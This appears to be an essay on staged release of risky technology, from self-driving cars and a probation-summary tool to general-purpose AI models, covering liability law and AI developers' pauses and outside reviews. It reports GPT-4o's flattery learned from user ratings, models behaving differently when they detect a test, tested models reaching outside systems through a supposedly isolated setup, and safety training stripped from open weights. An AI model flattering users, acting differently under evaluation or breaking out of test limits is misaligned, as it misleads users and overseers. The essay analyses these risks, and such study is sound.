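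RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, because buyers trust them sooner, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

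### What the estimate depends on

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the results of the user's assumptions, including how fast people will adopt automated vehicles and how fast the vehicles will improve. The model doesn't predict either rate.

In the early-release scenario, most of the lives are saved late. If adoption rose steadily and road deaths otherwise stayed level, less than a tenth of the lives saved by 2070 would be saved before 2035, because few people would have the cars yet. Early release saves more lives than delay mainly because most driving becomes very safe sooner.

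It is hard to know whether the cars are safer than human drivers at the start. If they were 10% less deadly, a company would need to drive them more than 20 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing it from deaths alone. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A mistake would cause relatively few deaths while the fleet was small. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would add about 40 deaths a year if they did 1% of the country's driving, and about 2,000 if they did half of it.

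RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered releasing cars known to be a little worse than human drivers. This might still save more lives overall if early use made the cars improve faster. It is the hardest case for early release to defend to a pedestrian, who would face a higher risk now so that other people could face a lower one later.

The argument also assumes that cars improve through use, and that they can't improve nearly as fast without wide release. Waymo's record supports the first assumption better than the second. Its driverless cars have covered less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, yet they have a much better injury record than human drivers. A company can evidently learn a great deal from a small fleet. RAND compares selling the cars widely at 10% safer with holding them back until they are nearly perfect, and leaves out the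 option of improving them with a small fleet first. But that option is slow. Google began the project in 2009, and most Americans still can't hail one of its cars.

Finally, early crashes must not delay adoption by much. Across RAND's two scenarios, each year of delay leads to an average of 26,000 more deaths by 2070. On the same rough assumptions as before, a public reaction that delayed the cars by two or three years would cancel all the gains made before 2035. Kalra warned that a major backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies. So far the damage has been narrower. One terrible crash helped end Cruise's driverless service, but Waymo kept expanding.

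Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report. Anyone can change the assumptions, so a sceptic can test the result without trusting its authors.

### Fewer deaths, but whose?

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a different objection in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, which would apply even if RAND's totals were right. He imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the number of pedestrians killed. Road deaths in the United States would fall from about 40,000 a year to about 22,600, but everyone killed would be a pedestrian, compared with about 7,500 pedestrians a year now. Anyone who mostly walked would be in far more danger.

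Koopman presents this mainly as a reason the public would reject the cars. Hansson's test adds a moral reason to reject them, since the arrangement doesn't work to the pedestrians' advantage. A release plan should therefore count harm to people who chose the system separately from harm to people who only live near it.

Koopman proposes a set of minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. They include being no worse than human drivers overall, causing no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and not increasing the total harm done by the transport system. Cars that are safer per mile can still fail the last standard. If cars were 10% safer per mile but so cheap that people travelled 12% further, deaths would rise slightly. Once a car meets all the standards, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect, so his view is closer to Kalra's than it might seem.

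Airbags are a hard case for Koopman's standard. Many of the people killed by early designs were children or small adults sitting close to the bag, which is the kind of concentrated risk he wants to rule out. His standard, applied strictly, might have delayed a device that saved tens of thousands of people. It might also have led manufacturers to redesign the bags sooner, or to warn parents earlier to put children in the back seat. A small first stage with good records of who was hurt could have revealed the problem without giving up most of the benefit.

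### How long should an early stage last?

Suppose a medical system would save 100 lives a month if released everywhere, but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people before anyone could withdraw it. A small early stage that was certain to reveal the fault would prevent 50 deaths on average. But each month it delayed full release would lead to an average of 95 deaths that the system could have prevented, because there is a 95% chance that it has no such fault. The stage would therefore save lives overall only if it lasted less than about 16 days.

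If the fault could kill 100,000 people, the same reasoning would justify a stage of more than four years. The developer could take as long as it needed if the system only saved its users time, because waiting would cause no deaths.

Real stages are more complicated, because they may miss the fault and the people in them already get some of the benefit. Still, a developer who argues for a short stage should be able to say how much benefit people lose with each month of waiting, compared with the best care or transport they could have in the meantime.

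### Recidiviz: no worse for any individual

Some developers reject this kind of trade. Recidiviz, a non-profit, makes software for American prisons, probation and parole services, including an AI tool that transcribes and summarises officers' meetings. A summary could wrongly record someone's denial of drug use as an admission, and that person could lose their liberty as a result. Writing for the organisation in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, Inagaki (2026) says that overall improvement "doesn't justify worse outcomes for any individual".

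Recidiviz releases the tool in four phases. At first, one or two officers use it for up to 20 meetings a week, and a human reviewer reads every output within two business days. The second phase allows up to five officers and 50 meetings a week, and adds an automated AI reviewer to the human ones. The third allows ten officers and 200 meetings, but human reviewers read only 10% of the outputs, including everything the automated reviewer flags. The fourth has no weekly cap. To advance, the tool must stay below error limits that get stricter at each phase, and a sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase.

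Serious errors count separately from inconvenient ones, so a thousand accurate timestamps can't make up for an invented confession. Many release plans for AI in hospitals and on roads would benefit from this rule.

The caps limit how many people an error can reach, but much of the later protection depends on the automated reviewer. People read ten per cent of 200 meetings, or 20, the same number as in the first phase, when there were a tenth as many meetings. If the automated reviewer misses a harmful error in the third phase, there is less than a one in ten chance that a human reviewer will read it. Inagaki gives no figures for the error limits. The feedback he describes comes from officers, but the people they supervise are best placed to say that a summary is false, and they have the most to lose.

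No tool could satisfy the principle if it were taken literally. Officers may be responsible for 80 to 100 people or more, and they make mistakes in their own notes. A tool that prevented a hundred of those mistakes would still make a few that the officer would not have made, and somebody would be worse off. The principle works better as a rule that someone must investigate and correct every serious error, however good the tool's average. It would also help to show people their own summaries before anyone acts on them.

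### Who pays for the harm?

In the United States, a pedestrian injured by a defective car can usually sue its maker without having bought the car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her companion. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The crash happened in 2019, so compensation through the courts can take longer than several stages of a release.

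Lawmakers can make compensation quicker and more certain. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a car that crashes while driving itself pays the victim first, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. California requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in claims before they test automated cars on its roads.

The law is less settled for developers of general-purpose AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a court has allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies suits under existing law as one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term. But if an AI agent acting for one company harms another company, the victim may have no contract with the agent's developer and may struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

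Several American proposals would make such claims easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties for violations, but these normally go to the government, whereas liability would send money to the person harmed. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, and developers could release several more generations of models in that time.

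Who pays for injuries in the early stages depends largely on whether the victim has to prove carelessness. A developer that tests thoroughly, starts small and watches closely may not have been careless if its system injures someone. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victim would then bear the loss, even though the developer gained the knowledge. Strict liability fits Hansson's condition better because it makes the developer pay regardless of care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has drafted a model state law that applies strict liability to the most advanced models and rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But the draft covers only catastrophic harm, so one person injured in a small first stage would probably still have to rely on other law.

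Other proposals would protect developers. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would limit their liability for the gravest harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes this kind of immunity as a "carrot" that rewards companies for audits and openness. It could encourage developers to report early failures that they might otherwise hide from lawyers. But under the Illinois bill, victims could have to pay for harm caused by a negligent developer that had published the required documents.

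The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for a replacement after incidents that included harm during testing. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which could exclude a model that causes harm during internal tests. In many cases it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Early stages are meant to find such defects, so the first people they harm may be the least likely to receive compensation.

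Those who delay a safer product have practically no liability to the people it would have saved. If a human driver kills someone in a city where a regulator has held back a safer car, the family can sue the driver but not, in practice, the regulator. Nobody could say which of that year's victims the safer car would have saved. Liability law therefore gives developers a reason to be careful but doesn't measure the harm caused by the delay, so a regulator that sets the length of a stage has to estimate that harm separately.

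## Does the comparison hold for general-purpose AI models?

A new payment feature does one job, which the bank knows before releasing it. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost any request, from writing a cover letter to answering a question about chest pain, so its maker can't list its uses in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate such models and deal with narrower systems.

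The same model can therefore be safety-critical in one conversation and harmless in the next. It also has no fixed operating conditions. Waymo decides when its cars start using freeways, but a chatbot gives medical advice as soon as a user asks.

### Four stages, from staff to anyone with a computer

A model consists mainly of a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading companies keep the file to themselves and offer a hosted service, in which customers send requests over the internet. A model can go through four stages:

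| Stage | Who can use the model | What the company can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Stop using it or restrict what it can reach |
| Vetted access | Organisations the company has approved | Withdraw their access |
| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account | Add filters, block users or return to an earlier version |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Publish a better version and hope people switch |

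Few models go through all four stages, and a company can skip one by accident. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. The model came in four sizes. OpenAI at first published the weights of only the smallest, which had 124 million, because it feared people would use the largest for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published the second size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

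OpenAI used those nine months to share samples of the models' writing so researchers could build programs to detect machine-written text. Outside partners studied how convincing readers found it. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the smaller models wrote worse, so their record was a poor guide to what people would do with the largest. A company also can't hold back a model for long if other people can build the same thing. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had made with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

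OpenAI moved to a hosted service with GPT-3 in 2020, which let it watch for misuse and cut customers off. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had worried a lot about political disinformation but had also caught people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. This is good evidence that real use reveals things planners miss.

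Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued more broadly in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing steadily stronger models gives people and governments time to understand them and adapt, which they would not have if a far stronger system arrived all at once. He added that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, for instance if deployment helped malicious users too much or sped up an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

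*How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) committed OpenAI to "iterative deployment" as a principle. The company no longer expected a single leap to human-level AI, and it described its caution over GPT-2 as a result of that older view. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later left the company, objected that OpenAI had already released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He worried that OpenAI would now want overwhelming evidence of danger before it slowed down.

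Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. This position is closer to the exception Altman described in 2023 than to the 2025 document.

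### The GPT-4o update: a canary that measured the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

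Before release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, in effect a canary release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company went ahead with the release because of users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

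A larger canary release wouldn't have helped. When a bank tries out new payment code, every failed payment is evidence of a fault, but flattery made people happier with the answers, at least at first, so it improved the new version's results. OpenAI had also used users' ratings both to train the model, in part, and to judge it, in part, so the test missed the same problem as the training.

After the update reached everyone, users complained that ChatGPT agreed with almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a more troubling case reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem. That night it changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours.

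The episode lasted five days, whereas Cerner took 16 months to warn doctors about the unknown queue. OpenAI could roll back quickly because it had kept the old version and ran every copy of the new one. But OpenAI couldn't take back anything the model had already told people, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

It also helped that people can notice flattery in a single conversation. If the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly more likely to talk people out of seeing a doctor, few users would have had reason to complain.

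OpenAI published its detailed account within a week of the rollback, and Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, likened it to a good postmortem of an outage. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a launch even when the ratings are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so each update had become riskier even without a new feature.

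### One model behind many products

Many companies build products on a model that another company hosts. A fault in that model then spreads as the fault in CrowdStrike's software did, through customers who may not know they share a supplier.

Sharing a model also weakens second opinions. Suppose a doctor's software misses one dangerous drug combination in 20, and so does the pharmacist's. If their errors are independent, both miss a combination about once in 400 times. If both run on the same model and always miss the same combinations, that rises to once in 20, and the second check adds nothing. A company that uses one AI model to review another's work has the same problem if the two were trained on similar data.

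Withdrawing a shared model can cause trouble too. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then had to suspend access to both before restoring it. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, says that the US government had taken the company's best models off the market for twenty days. Businesses that had built products on them needed another model. The more hospitals, banks and software firms depend on one model, the more harm withdrawing it will do, so its developer may hesitate longer before withdrawing it.

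### Wrong answers that look like right ones

A chatbot's errors can be harder to detect than those in payment code. If payment code loses a transfer, the ledgers stop matching, but if a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a legal appeal, the answer reads just as well as a correct one, and the user probably asked because they didn't know. Programming is a partial exception. Code written by a model may crash or fail a test, so the developer of a coding tool can use a canary release much as a bank does.

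Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters it uses to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Honest users soon complain about a filter that blocks too much, but a gap annoys nobody, and anyone who benefits from it has every reason to keep quiet.

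### Why a small first group has to be the right group

Suppose one user in a million wants to carry out a serious cyberattack and could do it with a new model's help. If the developer released the model to a random 1% of its 500 million users, the first stage would include about five such people instead of 500, but even one may be enough to cause serious harm. The group also wouldn't stay random, because someone planning an attack will try harder than most people to get in early.

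A bank can cap how much a thief takes from an account in a day, but nobody can cap the harm an attacker does with a newly discovered flaw in hospital software. Choosing the first users carefully therefore protects people better than just keeping their number low.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* puts their number at about 50 until shortly before the public launch in June, while TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts it at about 150. Giving defenders access first meant they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength, a benefit with no real counterpart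 in a bank's canary release.

In June Anthropic split access to one underlying model into two levels. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems filtered out requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacked some of those filters. Fewer than 5% of sessions needed the weaker model, although Anthropic admitted that the filters also caught harmless requests, including much ordinary biology.

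Anthropic kept the two levels in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

The vetted stage couldn't show whether Fable's new filters would stop the public, because its members had good intentions and weren't trying to get past them. Anthropic tested the filters separately by offering outsiders rewards for beating them. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A thousand members of the public could match that effort in an hour, and the first to succeed could post the method online.

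Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale, and it keeps records of all use for 30 days to help with this. This aim is sensible for a hosted service, where the company can still see what people are doing.

### Published weights

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the company ran every copy of the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, a later safety fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

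Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, a hospital can run it without sending patients' notes to another company, and no supplier can suddenly switch it off. For a model that can't do much harm, these benefits may easily justify giving up the ability to roll the model back.

A company can offer the model as a hosted service first and learn from its use while it can still reverse the decision. But a hosted model usually has filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks, so a good record as a hosted service is weak evidence that the downloaded copy will be safe. Before publishing the weights, the company has to assess what people could do with the model after removing every safeguard.

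### Risk before anyone outside has access

A pilot with its own staff is usually a bank's safest stage, but it may be one of the riskier stages for an advanced AI model, because staff can give the model access to the company's code and computers and may have it work on building the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that some forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

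Even testing a model can affect outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models under test got into other organisations' systems because a supposedly isolated test had an internet connection. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Anthropic concedes in its risk report that this may be more common than it believes.

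A gate placed only at public release would come too late for these risks. California's SB-53 goes further, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

### Can developers learn from mistakes in time?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the best-known argument against relying on trial and error in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that if developers can see a problem with AI and try again, they will probably fix it. So if AI causes a catastrophe, the most likely reason is that this process failed. He concludes that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on situations where trial and error doesn't work.

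Releasing AI feature by feature could fail because AI improves too quickly for anyone to react, because a system hides its faults, or because nobody thinks to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and shares the working design with the world without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth was especially critical of training models on human approval, because this training removes the faults people notice and leaves, or even encourages, the ones they don't.

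The GPT-4o update is a mild example of that last problem. But users noticed the flattery and OpenAI fixed it within days, so the episode also shows that a developer can recover from a bad measure through trial and error.

Wentworth's first step is too optimistic about developers. Organisations can go ahead despite a fault they can see, as Veterans Affairs did with its lost orders. Stronger gates would therefore help even in the cases that Wentworth sets aside as probably safe.

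Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more confident in gradual learning. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers an answer to Wentworth, though it isn't a direct reply. They distinguish inventing a capability from adopting it, and expect adoption by organisations to take decades. A hospital or power company won't give an AI system control of anything important until it has worked reliably on less important tasks. A system that badly misunderstood instructions would fail at those tasks first, and people would correct or reject it.

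They also think that many defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't distinguish a shoe seller's request for a persuasive email from a password thief's, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. If such defences are strong, one faulty model does less damage.

This is a fair description of how careful institutions buy technology, but not all institutions are careful. Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model to illustrate why AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work, yet hundreds of hospitals had it before anyone published a large independent test. People can also use ChatGPT without going through an institution. They can ask it whether to stop taking a medicine even if no hospital has approved it for that purpose.

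In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with forecasters who expect much faster change than they do. The two sides agreed that today's AI can be treated as a normal technology, but that a system that could do nearly everything people can would not be one if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI progress inside a company would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on outside organisations adopting AI slowly, and that delay offers little protection if the developer is the first to rely on the model.

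Stelling and colleagues add that other industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. After an air crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix the remaining aircraft. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, raised a different doubt. If each new model is only slightly better than those already available, the change is already gradual, and a staged release adds little. Staging would also add little if a company tested thoroughly, left a margin for error and monitored misuse well, though Stein-Perlman thought no company was yet doing all of this very well.

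However, small advances add up. Ten releases that each improve a model by 10% make it about 2.6 times as good, and all ten could pass a canary release that compares each version only with the one before it. Stein-Perlman expected staging to matter more once a fairly small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they presented significant risks, so by Stein-Perlman's reasoning staging has become more valuable.

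### Pauses and outside reviews in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out new restrictions. The company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

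The last of these adds a wait between finishing a model and relying on it, where companies have usually had none. Two weeks would have been long enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery, but not the gap in Anthropic's own filters, which lasted eleven months. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and has proposed 60 to 90 days for a future law. A wait of any length works as a gate only if the company decides beforehand what result would extend it.

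*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the 14 days inadequate and compared AI developers to someone driving in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly instead of stopping. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei had anticipated such criticism. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he pointed out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a company's lead.

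Outsiders also can't easily tell what a pause involves. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural break between training runs. Published commitments don't settle such questions well. When Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as a pause, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

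METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does some of the outside checking. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Using other evidence as well, METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If a model is safe because of what it can't do, its clean record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will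 be safe.

A second review, in November, covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Warning thresholds are useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed them. The public can't check whether the July models did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

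Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges is right about this. British regulators could fine TSB whether or not the bank agreed with them, while Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. Anthropic did not use that right or its right to redact.

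Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what should happen next. Mills reports that many no longer think the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal denies it to criminals but, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "doesn't make it safe." The risks of internal use remain, and fewer people can discover the model's faults.

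Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell narrower products based on them, for uses such as science or business. The comparison with banking would then fit better, because a company could test a single-purpose product, limit what it does and notice when it fails.
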